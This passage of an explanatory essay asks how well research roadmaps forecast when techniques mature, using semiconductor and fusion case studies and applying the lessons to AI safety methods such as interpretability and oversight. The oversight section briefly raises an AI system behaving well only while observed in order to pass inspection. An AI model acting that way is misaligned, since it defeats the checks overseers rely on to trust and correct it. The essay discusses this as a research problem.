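# How reliable are research roadmaps for forecasting when AI safety techniques will mature?

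## What does a research roadmap predict, and how can it be scored?

A research roadmap is a published plan that sets out the technical steps to a goal, usually with dates. The computer-chip industry planned around one for decades, fusion researchers have written several that end in a power plant, and people who work on AI safety (keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm) now publish their own. The safety roadmaps list methods for finding out what an AI system is doing and whether people can trust it, and some give years by which methods should be ready. The accuracy of these dates matters a great deal if a company or government builds more powerful systems on the assumption that a method will be ready on time.

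People write roadmaps for several reasons, and forecasting is only one of them. Robert Galvin, a former head of the electronics company Motorola who wanted scientists to adopt roadmaps, described a roadmap in *Science Roadmaps* (1998) as "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry". Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, list three main uses: getting experts to agree on what a field needs, helping them forecast developments, and coordinating the work of separate groups. They add that a roadmap can serve as a marketing tool. Readers can't tell from a date alone whether the writer believed it or chose it to coordinate suppliers or impress a funder.

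### Targets and forecasts

Suppose a laboratory wants a tool that detects when an AI model is lying. Its dated roadmap might forecast a tool that works on small models by 2028, one that works on large models by 2030, and everyday use by 2032. A tech tree is a diagram of research steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and it need not include dates. If the laboratory drew the same three steps as an undated tree, it would still be predicting that nobody will build the large-model tool before the small-model one. An outsider could check whether anyone reached the steps, and in what order, but not whether each step came early or late.

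A target is a date that people aim for, as in "we aim to have the large-model tool by the end of 2030." A forecast says when they expect to have it, as in "we think there is a 60% chance of having it by the end of 2030." A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met, as in "if our budget doubles next year, we expect it by the end of 2030." The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* warns that businesses frequently confuse forecasts with goals, and that managers often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Occasionally a published target comes with a forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set itself a goal for attacking its own safeguards to find their weak points. It gave a target of January 1, 2027 and added that it had "moderate confidence" of success, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap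 Updates*.

A missed target need not mean that anyone forecast badly, since managers sometimes set ambitious dates on purpose. But the miss still disrupts any plan that relied on the date, so targets and forecasts should be scored the same way and recorded separately. A conditional forecast should be scored only if its condition held, which lets forecasters excuse a miss by citing a condition they never stated. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that experts tend to assume normal conditions without stating so, and to say that "all bets are off" if conditions change drastically. Forecasters who want that excuse should write the condition down beforehand.

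### When is a technique mature?

A date means little unless it is clear what should have happened by then. Engineers often define this with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from a scientific principle to proven use. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, with seven levels, in 1974. The National Academies date the expansion to nine levels to a 1995 white paper. The table paraphrases the nine levels and shows how many years had passed when GPS, the satellite navigation system, reached each one, as given in *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012).

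| Level | What it requires | GPS event | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers find that radio signals from Sputnik reveal its orbit | start |
| 2 | A concept or application | TRANSIT, the first space-based navigation system | 6.0 |
| 3 | Proof of concept | TIMATION, the first three-dimensional one | 11.0 |
| 4 | Working components in the laboratory | Successful tests of early Air Force and Navy satellites | 12.1 |
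| 5 | Working components in realistic conditions | Tests of receivers on simulated satellites | 14.1 |
| 6 | A prototype in realistic conditions | First Block I satellite in orbit, tested with receivers | 16.3 |
| 7 | A prototype in the conditions of actual use | Three Block II satellites in operation | 19.6 |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by tests | Enough satellites for initial operation | 21.4 |
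| 9 | The finished system, proven in use | Full constellation of 24 satellites | 22.7 |

Satellite navigation took nearly twelve years to go from proof of concept to full operation. A promise at the start to deliver it in eleven years would have been exactly right for the proof of concept, but the full system took about twice that long. Anyone scoring a roadmap has to decide first which level of maturity counts as "done", because almost any predicted date can be called correct under a loose enough definition.

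A safety technique is mature when it works reliably enough, on the systems that matter, for people to base decisions on it. That corresponds to level 8 or 9 of NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, whose software column applies fairly well to AI. Level 3 requires limited functions that validate the critical properties, level 6 requires prototypes that run on full-scale realistic problems, and level 9 requires a system that has operated successfully in its real setting. A lie detector that works on a small model built for the experiment is at about level 3. Unlike satellites, AI models keep being replaced by their developers. If inspectors qualified a tool on last year's model, they have, strictly, shown only that it worked under last year's conditions.

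It takes years to get from a successful demonstration to something safe to rely on, partly because real use brings demands that the demonstration never included. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* covers a study of three aircraft technologies that reached level 6 but never got onto a new aircraft. One was riblets, a surface treatment that cuts drag. The study's team blamed the operating environment and noted that the readiness assessment had left out reliability and ease of maintenance. Some industries include this wait in their definitions. In Petronas' *TRL Definition*, the Malaysian oil company's seven-level scale, equipment counts as "field proven" only after more than three years of operation with acceptable reliability.

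A few successes are weak evidence about rare failures. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most about 3/*n* per trial. The statistician Hanley published this rule of thumb in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note for surgeons, explains it. Twenty flawless trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 15%, and showing that a method fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars and concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

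The technology readiness level at which a project starts also affects how reliable its dates are. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared planned and actual durations for 28 NASA programmes. The average overrun fell with each higher starting level, from 78% at level 4 to 7% at level 8. Each level had only about six programmes, so the exact figures are uncertain, and at least one programme at every level finished close to schedule.

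### Three scores

The slip ratio is the time a step actually took divided by the time planned for it. A step planned for 4 years that takes 10 has a slip ratio of 2.5, and a step that finishes on time has a ratio of 1. Because it is a ratio, it can be used to compare a two-year software project with a twenty-year reactor project. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true within a stated margin of their date. The margin matters because a forecaster allowed five years either way will hit more often than one allowed six months. The third score is a yes or no for whether anyone ever reached the step.

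That last score is the easiest to forget. Suppose five steps begin at the same time and come up for review twelve years later.

| Step | Planned years | Actual years | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| D | 4 | unfinished after 12 | at least 3.0 |
| E | 3 | unfinished after 12 | at least 4.0 |

A reviewer who counts only the three finished steps gets a median slip ratio of 2.0 and a hit rate of one in three, with a one-year margin. Counting all five lowers the hit rate to one in five and raises the median slip ratio to 2.5. That median won't change whatever happens to D and E, because both have already passed 2.5. A mean can't be calculated yet, because the final slip ratios for D and E are unknown and those steps may never finish. The unfinished steps are the ones that have slipped most, so leaving them out makes the record look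 better than it was.

A similar distortion arises with recent goals. Anthropic met the goal mentioned above in October 2026, almost three months early. If early successes like this were counted immediately but unfinished goals were set aside until they came due, the record would fill with successes. Waiting until a whole batch of goals has come due, then scoring all of them, avoids this.

### The planning fallacy and the reference class

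In a 1977 report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have often missed earlier schedules. They wrote that wishful thinking explains some of the error, but that it often appears even when people are penalized for it. They attributed the error to an "internal approach", in which planners think through the parts of the job in front of them and ignore each possible mishap because it looks unlikely. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 40%. Planners who add slack rarely add enough, because the new estimate stays too close to their first guess.

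Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students who were near the end of an undergraduate thesis when they would hand it in. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, a slip ratio of about 1.6. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had estimated. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true ratio was higher.

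In a further experiment, the researchers had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3% and past experience of any kind 7%. When the researchers told another group to connect their past experience with the prediction, the optimism disappeared. The thesis students' estimates were still useful, because those who predicted a longer time did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. When a forecaster's errors are this regular, other people can correct the predicted dates.

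As a correction, Kahneman and Tversky proposed an "external approach", which is to ask how long such projects usually last. Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a textbook he was helping to write. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces his account, in which he asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. After some thought, the colleague replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven or eight years. The colleague had known this all along but had not connected it with their own book.

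Those similar teams form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their record can help forecast it. A wider class provides more data, but its cases may have less in common with the new one. The forecaster starts from the class average and moves away from it only as far as the evidence about the particular case justifies. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. If the correlation between the publisher's past predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the correlation is zero, the publisher should predict the average.

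Research is harder to forecast. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question so nearly unique that forecasters have little or no past record to go on. Their partial solution was to compare percentage cost overruns instead of absolute costs. Development projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in their absolute costs, but their percentage overruns are comparable because they reflect how realistic the planning was. The slip ratio applies the same idea to time. It is less clear whether this works for forecasts of real discoveries, and Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically. Even so, by 2005 the American Planning Association was recommending reference classes alongside conventional methods for non-routine projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

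### Interpretability, oversight and the date that matters

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-standing aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which was to break a model down into components that people can understand and to describe how these interact to produce its behaviour. Some tools are more modest, such as the improved "lens" in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, between input and answer. For safety, the hope is that an inspector could find a plan or a deception that the model never put into words.

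Oversight covers the methods by which people, often helped by AI, check whether an AI system's work and conduct are acceptable. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes one part of this, testing whether models stay honest and harmless across a broad range of circumstances. A person can read and judge a short computer program, but cannot read a month's output from a thousand AI agents. They may have to use another AI to look for faults in it, and then decide how far to trust that AI. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists the accuracy of such evaluations among the main obstacles to making AI safe, along with "adversarial dynamics". A system could pass inspection by behaving well only while it is being observed. Interpretability could help there by giving the people doing the checking another source of evidence.

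Either kind of technique is useful only if it is ready before the systems that need it. A technique's capability date is the date by which AI becomes powerful enough to need it. Suppose that a laboratory starts work in 2027 on a method that it expects to take four years, and that the capability date is 2033. The laboratory has six years to finish, so the method will be on time if its slip ratio is no more than 6/4, or 1.5. At the slip ratio of 2.5 from the earlier example, the method arrives in 2037, four years late. If the capability date is 2030 instead, the method is late even with no slip.

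Capability dates change. Many current checks depend on reading what a model writes while it works through a problem, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the sooner its developers will need a method for examining its internals.

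## How accurate were the semiconductor industry's roadmaps?

The semiconductor industry, which makes computer chips, shared a roadmap from 1992 until 2015. The industry revised it every few years, and it gave dates up to 15 years ahead for how small circuits would be, how much a memory chip would hold and many other quantities. Every date in the first edition has passed. Circuits shrank faster than the roadmap required, but memory chips fell behind it, and later editions were far too optimistic about processor speed and about two major changes to factories.

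### How the roadmaps were made

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he expected a doubling every two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. By the early 1990s chipmakers found the pace harder to sustain, and US firms had lost their lead in market share to Japan, as Kyu recounts in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*.

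The industry drew up its first roadmaps at workshops in 1987 and 1988 to plan the work of SEMATECH, a new research consortium of US chipmakers. In April 1991, a US government advisory committee brought nearly 100 people together in North Carolina to ask whether the industry could get about one generation ahead of its trend by 2000, with circuit features of 0.12 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Spencer and Seidel write in *International Technology Roadmaps* that people in the industry generally thought it could, but questioned whether doing so was worth the money. Both worked at SEMATECH, and Seidel chaired one of the working groups for the broader roadmap that followed.

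The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose technology committee Moore chaired, organised that roadmap. About 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. They worked in 11 groups on subjects such as lithography (printing the circuit patterns), wiring and packaging. The groups had circulated a draft beforehand, and they alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed or took their disagreements to an open debate. The association published new national editions in 1994 and 1997. Industry bodies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. By 2001 it had 839 expert contributors. More than half worked for chipmakers, and 185 for their equipment and materials suppliers.

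At three years per generation, a 15-year horizon covered five generations of chips. Kyu describes how the work on them was divided. Companies paid for the first two generations, for which they mostly knew what to do and had to test machines and processes until they worked reliably. For the third and fourth, researchers had several candidate technologies and had to find out which would work. Many requirements of the fifth had no known solution, and universities, government laboratories and consortia were expected to lead the search for one.

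The tables in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) used colours to show how close manufacturers were to a solution. White meant that they had one and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to manufacture the thing. Contributors called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". Red covered both targets that the industry was expected to reach eventually, perhaps late, and targets that it was expected never to reach. The contributors complained that some readers took every number as certain whatever its colour, which they called "a serious mistake".

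The wall was a poor forecast of where shrinking would stop. The 1999 edition placed it at 100 nanometres and warned that it could block progress by 2005. The 2001 edition changed that date to 2003. Chipmakers were selling processors with 90-nanometre features in May 2004.

The roadmaps' dates are hard to classify as targets or forecasts because the contributors described them as both. The 2001 edition presents its tables as "best current estimates" of when each technology would arrive. But a central committee set the headline figures, partly to keep up the historical pace and partly to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) describes the roadmap as less a forecasting exercise than a way to show where research should focus. It adds that the dates could reasonably guide forecasts where a solution or an acceptable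 workaround was known.

### Scoring the 1992 table

Spencer and Seidel reproduce the main table from the 1992 workshop. Its first column describes the chips of 1992, which had features of 0.5 micrometres and, for memory chips, held 16 megabits (16 million bits). The next five columns project forward in three-year steps to 2007, when features were expected to be 0.10 micrometres and memory chips to hold 16 gigabits, about a thousand times as much. The slip ratios below are measured from 1992. The outcomes for feature size come from the 2001 ITRS, except the last, which is the date Kyu gives for processors.

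| Line in the 1992 table | Planned | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size 0.35 µm | 1995 | 1995 | 1.00 |
| Feature size 0.25 µm | 1998 | 1997 | 0.83 |
| Feature size 0.18 µm | 2001 | 1999 | 0.78 |
| Feature size 0.12 µm | 2004 | 2001, at 0.13 µm | 0.75 |
| Feature size 0.10 µm | 2007 | 2004, at 0.09 µm | 0.80 |
| 1 gigabit per memory chip | 2001 | Half that in production in 2001 | above 1 |
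| 16 gigabits per memory chip | 2007 | 2018 | 1.73 |
| Memory chip area 500 mm² | 2001 | 127 mm² in 2001 | none |
| Processor area 800 mm² | 2001 | 310 mm² in 2001 | none |
| Wafers up to 400 mm across | from 1998 | 300 mm from 2001, never 400 mm | none |

Feature size was the most important line in the roadmap because nearly everything else depended on it, and the industry reached every step on time or early. The fourth row is a little generous because it counts 0.13 as meeting a forecast of 0.12, but the roadmap's own contributors changed that entry to 0.13 in 1994 and kept the date of 2004. With a margin of one year, only two of the five steps count as hits, since the other three came two or three years early. Early arrival is good for people who buy computers, but it is a serious problem for a supplier developing a machine for 2004 if customers want it in 2001.

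These dates are for the first firms to reach each size. In about 1995, when the first 0.35-micrometre processors appeared, Spencer and Seidel described the memory chips of the day as 0.5-micrometre products. They expected factories then under construction to make 0.35-micrometre chips before the end of the decade. A forecast for the typical factory would have needed later dates.

The 1991 workshop's more ambitious schedule was more accurate than the 1992 table for the later steps, so the people who doubted that the faster schedule was worth the money were wrong about what their industry would do. The workshop's schedule called for 0.18 micrometres in 1998 and 0.12 in 2000. The industry reached 0.18 in 1999 and 0.13 in 2001, a year late each time. The 1992 table's dates for these steps were two and three years too late.

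Memory chips held less than planned in the 1992 table, but in 2001 they stored it more densely. The 2001 ITRS lists 512-megabit chips in production that year, half the planned gigabit. Samsung began mass production of a 16-gigabit chip in January 2018, about eleven years after the date in the 1992 table. The plan for 2001 was one gigabit on 500 square millimetres, or about 0.21 gigabits per square centimetre. The production chips of 2001 held 0.42 gigabits per square centimetre, twice the planned density, on about a quarter of the planned area. They held less memory than planned because manufacturers had chosen to make smaller chips.

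Keeping chips small saves money, because more of them fit on a wafer. By 2001 the contributors were planning to keep processors at about the same size until 2016, whereas their predecessors had expected them to reach 1,250 square millimetres by 2007. The largest area that lithography machines could print in one exposure was 800 square millimetres, and the contributors expected it to fall to 572 for economic reasons. A slip ratio makes no sense for the area lines, because nobody was still trying to reach those sizes.

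How accurate the memory forecast looks also depends on what counts as finished, as it did for satellite navigation. The 2001 edition lists 2-gigabit chips "at introduction" in 2001, a stage that covers early samples. By that standard, memory was ahead of the 1992 plan. The 1992 table doesn't settle which standard to use, because its dates were for the start of production but some of its entries described each generation once it had matured.

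The 1992 table gave wafer size as a range of 200 to 400 millimetres for most of its later years, which was almost certain to include the right size. The 1994 edition settled on 300 millimetres, and factories began to adopt that size in volume in 2001. If the 1992 entry meant that wafers larger than 200 millimetres would arrive in 1998, the slip ratio was 1.5.

### Processor speed

A processor's clock speed is the rate of the signal that paces its operations, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of ticks per second. The 2001 ITRS forecast speeds of 1.7 GHz in 2001, 4.0 in 2004, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. The forecast was about right for three years, and Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004. Clock speeds then almost stopped increasing. Ten years later, standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite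 Forecast Fallacies* (2014).

Later editions lowered the forecast in stages. The 2005 edition assumed growth of 18% a year, the 2007 edition 8% and the 2011 edition 4%. The 2011 edition forecast a rise from 3.6 GHz in 2010 to 4.6 GHz in 2016, less than a sixth of what the 2001 edition had predicted for that year. It forecast 6.7 GHz for 2026, a speed the 2001 edition had expected in 2007. Even if the revised forecast was right, an increase expected to take 6 years would take 25, a slip ratio of about 4.2.

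The cause was heat. Until then, chipmakers had relied on a set of rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, to 0.7 times its former length and width. If they also reduce its voltage to 0.7 times the old value, it switches about 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses for switching is roughly proportional to

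capacitance × voltage² × clock speed,

where capacitance measures how much charge each switch has to move. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its old value, so the power becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. The transistor takes up half the area too, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Engineers could double the number of transistors, run them 40% faster and cool the chip as before.

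This works only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold. But a transistor still leaks a little current below its threshold. At a given temperature, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leak by roughly ten or more, and making the transistor smaller does not help. With hundreds of millions of transistors on a chip, the leakage alone becomes a large source of heat, so engineers had to stop lowering the voltage at the old rate. If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. The insulating layer under the control electrode had also become so thin, at less than two nanometres, that electrons were leaking straight through it.

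The roadmap's contributors knew about all this. Dennard's 1974 paper had already pointed out that the current below the threshold voltage would not scale like everything else. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed microprocessor research at Intel, showed a chart that compared the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. The 2001 ITRS projected that within 15 years the power of high-performance processors would reach 25 times what their packaging could handle. It also noted that leakage in low-power chips was rising tenfold with each generation. The contributors left it to chip designers to close the gap and kept the forecast of 28.8 GHz in the table.

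The roadmap contained a forecast and, in a different chapter, a strong reason to doubt it. Its contributors had seen many predicted limits prove wrong, and some people in the industry were more optimistic than they were. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 GHz by 2010, nearly three times the roadmap's figure for that year. The roadmap's 28.8 GHz figure was reasonable as a statement of what designers would have to achieve to continue the trend, but as a forecast it depended on somebody solving the power problem, a condition the table omitted. Chipmakers responded to the power problem by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which raised total performance without a faster clock.

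### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography and larger wafers

In optical lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines of the 2000s used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the proposed replacement, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The 2001 ITRS predicted that ordinary optical lithography would be inadequate starting with the 45-nanometre generation, due in 2010, and named EUV and a method using electron beams as candidates to succeed it.

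EUV was not ready, so manufacturers made the chips without it. They put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpened the image, and split dense patterns into two or more exposures. The 2011 edition attributed the delay to weak light sources, slow light-sensitive coatings and the difficulty of making flawless masks. Its new dates for EUV were 2013 for memory and 2015 for processors. In a model used by its contributors, the number of masks needed to make a processor would peak at 65 if EUV arrived in 2015 and at nearly 80 if it arrived two years later.

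Samsung announced the first commercial production with EUV in October 2018, for processors. The slip ratio for the 2001 edition's forecast was about 1.9. For the 2011 edition, it was about 1.8 for processors and at least 3.5 for memory. The 2011 forecast was not much better than the 2001 forecast, even though researchers knew far more about the obstacles by then.

Semiconductor Engineering traces claims that optical lithography was ending back to 1977. Spencer and Seidel report that planners at SEMATECH's 1987 and 1988 workshops considered X-rays for 0.35-micrometre chips, and that the industry decided only in 1994 to extend its existing ultraviolet method to that size. Planners were repeatedly too pessimistic about the old method and too optimistic about its replacement. These errors are connected, because each improvement to the old machines made the new ones less urgent.

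The roadmaps were less accurate about larger wafers, which save money because a factory gets more chips from each wafer it processes. The 2001 edition forecast high-volume production on 450-millimetre wafers for around 2013, 12 years after the move to 300-millimetre wafers. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced that they would work together on the change. By 2011 five large companies had committed $4.4 billion to a consortium for developing the tools, and that year's edition forecast production for 2015 to 2016. As of December 2026, no factory mass-produces chips on 450-millimetre wafers, and the industry may never make the switch. The slip ratio is therefore at least 2.1 for the 2001 edition and at least 3 for the 2011 edition.

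The problem was largely economic. Semiconductor Engineering reported that speakers at a 2014 industry panel said about 80% of the cost of a wafer came from tools that process it by area. These tools take longer to process a larger wafer, so most of the expected saving disappears. Equipment suppliers would have had to pay to redesign their machines for a modest gain that went mainly to their customers.

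Some difficult steps came earlier than at least one edition of the roadmap forecast. The 2001 ITRS suggested that transistors with more than one control surface, which leak less, might enter production by about 2007. Contributors later moved the date to 2015. The first company then announced production in 2011, and that year's edition recorded the step as four years early. Compared with the 2001 date, it was four years late, with a slip ratio of about 1.7. Anyone scoring a roadmap that is revised repeatedly should decide in advance which edition to use, because the latest will nearly always look most accurate, as contributors have had the most time to correct it.

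### Did the roadmap fulfil itself?

The roadmap may have predicted feature size well because it caused what it predicted. A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and software from many separate firms, and a supplier may need years to develop its part. If every supplier expects customers to want 0.18-micrometre equipment in 2001, all the parts are ready that year, but if they disagree about the date, the whole generation has to wait for the slowest supplier. The 2011 contributors accepted this explanation "to a certain extent", because companies had measured themselves against the roadmap and it had encouraged research.

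The move to 300-millimetre wafers shows how coordination can help. Chipmakers wanted to carry the wafers between machines automatically, but every supplier had its own design. After years of discussion, industry consortia got the suppliers to agree on one system, which no supplier could have done alone.

But the circuits came two or three years early, which fits competition better than coordination, since coordinating on a date should make things arrive on that date. The 2001 edition notes that chipmakers often treated the roadmap's figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule to lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. If so, the roadmap sped up progress by giving every company a target to beat, and this made its own dates less accurate.

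The trend was also much older than the roadmap. Moore's law had held for about 25 years by 1992, and the workshop's figures for feature size and complexity followed it. In 1994 many experts doubted that the pace could continue, but the group could not agree on how it would slow, so they assumed it would continue. Anyone could have produced much the same dates in 1992 by extending the historical trend, without consulting 200 experts. The pace later quickened, from about three years per generation to two between 1995 and 2001. The roadmap may have contributed, but demand for faster processors was also rising, and there was no similar industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

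Coordination probably helped the industry deliver things that its members knew how to make and wanted to buy, but it does not by itself explain why the feature-size forecast was accurate. The same organisation, with the same companies and suppliers, also produced the failed forecasts for clock speed, EUV and 450-millimetre wafers. The effort to coordinate 450-millimetre wafers was one of the largest of all, and no agreement could reduce the transistor leakage that limited clock speed. Kyu, who studied whether the roadmaps had any effect, reached a similarly modest conclusion, that they served as guides for decisions and a standard for judging results. They contained no plans for carrying out the research and took no account of markets, which may be why they failed to predict the choice of smaller memory chips.

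### When "32 nanometres" stopped being a length

Later editions are also hard to score because the names of chip generations gradually stopped matching any measurement on the chip. The ITRS originally named each generation, or "node", after the half-pitch of memory chips. This is half the distance from one wire to the next in the densest part of the circuit, or about the width of a wire. For years the other dimensions shrank roughly in proportion, so one number could represent them all.

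By 2001 the different measures of feature size no longer matched. In the 130-nanometre generation, the half-pitch was 130 nanometres for memory chips but 150 for processors. The gate, the part of a transistor that turns it on and off, was only 65 nanometres long in the fastest processors. If "feature size" in the 1992 table meant gate length, the industry had passed the table's final target of 0.10 micrometres by 2001, and the slip ratio was at most 0.6 instead of 0.8.

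By 2011, a chip's node name did not correspond to any particular dimension. Processors sold as 32-nanometre chips had been available since March 2010. For 2011, the ITRS table gives a half-pitch of 38 nanometres for processors and 36 for memory, and a gate length of 24 for fast processors. The ITRS contributors had by then stopped using the word "node", and complained that press releases caused confusion by claiming faster progress on undefined criteria.

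How accurate a forecast looks can depend on the measure. The 2001 edition forecast the 22-nanometre generation for 2016, and Kyu dates the first processors with that name to April 2012. That gives a slip ratio of 0.73, as good as any in the 1992 table. But the 2001 forecast was for half-pitch, and in 2011 the contributors still expected memory chips to reach 22 nanometres between 2015 and 2016. By that measure the industry was roughly on time. The definition of "production" also loosened. The 2001 definition required a second company to start production within three months of the first, but the 2011 definition required only one company.

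The last edition of the ITRS was dated 2015. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, also covers whole computing systems and published its first report in 2017. That report, like the older roadmaps, covers about 15 years, so in December 2026 roughly six years of its forecasts cannot yet be checked, including those for the distant dates on which the older roadmaps were least accurate. A fair score will have to use measurable dimensions, because a company can meet a deadline for a "2-nanometre" chip simply by giving a chip that name.

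## Why did fusion roadmaps miss their dates?

In July 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan for a nuclear fusion power station. The planners expected a demonstration plant to start up in 1998 if they got enough money. As of December 2026 no country has one. The money never came, and many fusion scientists blame the delay on the lack of funding. They have a good case for the power station, which nobody tried to build. But researchers also missed the dates for earlier, easier goals while their funding was rising, and the schedules of two later projects that governments did fund have stretched to roughly two to four times their original length.

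A fusion reactor forces together the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Most researchers have used magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others have used lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel. Both groups have aimed first for breakeven, when the fusion reactions release as much energy as it took to create the conditions for them.

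### Five budgets and five dates

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) did not know how much money its fusion program would get, so its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five paths, called "Logics". The table shows what each would cost from 1978 until its demonstration plant opened. The exact opening dates come from *Fusion* (1979), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

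| Path | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | not given |
| II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path II would have delivered its plant 12 years later than path IV and would still have cost more, mainly because the government would have had to pay running costs for longer.

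Path III was the planners' reference case and the source of the hope for fusion electricity by 2000. Its planned budget, which would pay for a series of tokamaks, started at $410 million in 1978 and peaked at just over $1 billion in 1995, in 1978 dollars. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would open in mid-1981 and be the first to burn deuterium and tritium. A prototype power reactor, or a machine to test whether the plasma could keep itself hot, would follow in 1985. A third machine would make net electricity from 1991, and the demonstration plant would open in 1998.

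The planners allowed for disappointing physics too. They intended to develop two rivals to the tokamak, the magnetic mirror and the theta pinch, and to grade each approach "good", "fair" or "poor" at a set date, starting with the tokamak in 1979. In their pessimistic case for the tokamak, the demonstration plant slipped to 2005. A poor grade led to a reassessment, and they gave no opening date for a plant in that case. They also listed 21 things to develop, from plasma heating to plant maintenance, and only four were physics.

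The plan was a careful set of forecasts, each conditional on a budget. The planners warned against following it blindly. They did not estimate how likely each budget was because, they said, others would decide the funding. They also wrote that they could not say in general whether a faster path was riskier, since haste adds risk but a bigger budget can reduce it.

### The 1980 Act and the money that followed

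Congress adopted the goal four years later. Representative Mike McCormack of Washington state introduced a first version of the bill, which the Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, opposed as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). The final version, Congress's *Public Law 96-386* (1980), called for a fusion engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". In his *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, President Carter (1980) gave the date as 2000 and called the experimental results so far "highly encouraging".

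The Act set goals, but Congress decides each year's spending separately. The Act's sponsors envisaged budget increases of 25% in each of the fiscal years 1982 and 1983, and a doubling within seven years, before inflation. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) found that the budget was 24% below their figure by 1983. The Department of Energy had by then dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It planned instead to build a single intermediate machine, choosing the design after 1988, and to leave the rest to industry. It had also failed to send Congress the management plan that the Act required by January 1982.

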